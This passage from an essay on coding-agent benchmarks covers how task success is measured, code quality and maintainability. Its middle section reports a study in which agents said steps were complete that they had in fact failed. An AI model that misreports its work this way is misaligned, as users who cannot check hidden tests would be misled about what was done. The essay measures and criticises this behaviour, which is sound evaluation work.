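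That reasoning has two mistakes. First, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes every part in half of the tasks and 40% of the parts in the other half. It passes 70% of the parts overall but resolves about half of the tasks. Second, the 70% comes from attempts at the full upgrade, so it already includes any drop caused by the length of the task.

RoadmapBench's builders could make the proper comparison with extra runs. For the five-part Optuna task, they would prepare five starting points, each containing the maintainers' code for four of the parts, and have the agent write the missing one. Multiplying the five success rates would give the expected success rate for the full task. This would take several runs for each starting point, and the agent might find clues in the maintainers' code. The method would work best for upgrades like Optuna's, whose parts hardly interact, but a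 long-task effect seems more likely when the parts do interact.

### What the scores leave unmeasured

A RoadmapBench score measures how often an agent can follow a detailed specification within two hours, not whether the agent can decide what a release should contain or how users should call its code.

The scores also don't show whether an agent accurately reports its failures. A user who asks for an upgrade has no hidden tests and may have to rely on the agent's report. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, agents had failed 57% of the steps that they reported as complete without naming a shortcoming, compared with 65% of all steps, so their reports were almost useless on average. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. It had failed 26% of the steps that it reported as complete, compared with 43% of all its steps.

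The tests also don't measure code quality, as both Xu and colleagues and Le and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can pass every test with code that duplicates existing functions, ignores the project's conventions or is hard to understand. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers decide whether to merge patches written for SWE-bench tasks, and concluded that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass the tests. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, which the projects had adopted, so rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is worse than the reference. METR therefore compares each model's acceptance rate with 68% rather than 100%.

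*Introducing FrontierCode*, from the company Cognition, describes a benchmark that includes such judgments in its score. Each task has a list of "blockers", faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution with any blocker scores 0, and the others earn credit according to a longer checklist. On the 50 hardest of the 150 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Because these are the hardest tasks, the figures don't show how often agents write poor code in general. Applying a similar checklist to version upgrades that already pass their tests would show how many a maintainer could release.

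Maintainability is harder to judge from a single upgrade, since its effects appear when someone next changes the code. A chain like those in *SWE-CHAIN* tests it indirectly, because an agent that writes tangled code has to work with it later. A more direct test would use two copies of the same release that pass the same tests, one written by the maintainers and one by an agent. A second agent would try the next upgrade on each copy. If it did consistently worse on the first agent's copy, that code would be harder to maintain in a way the original tests did not detect.
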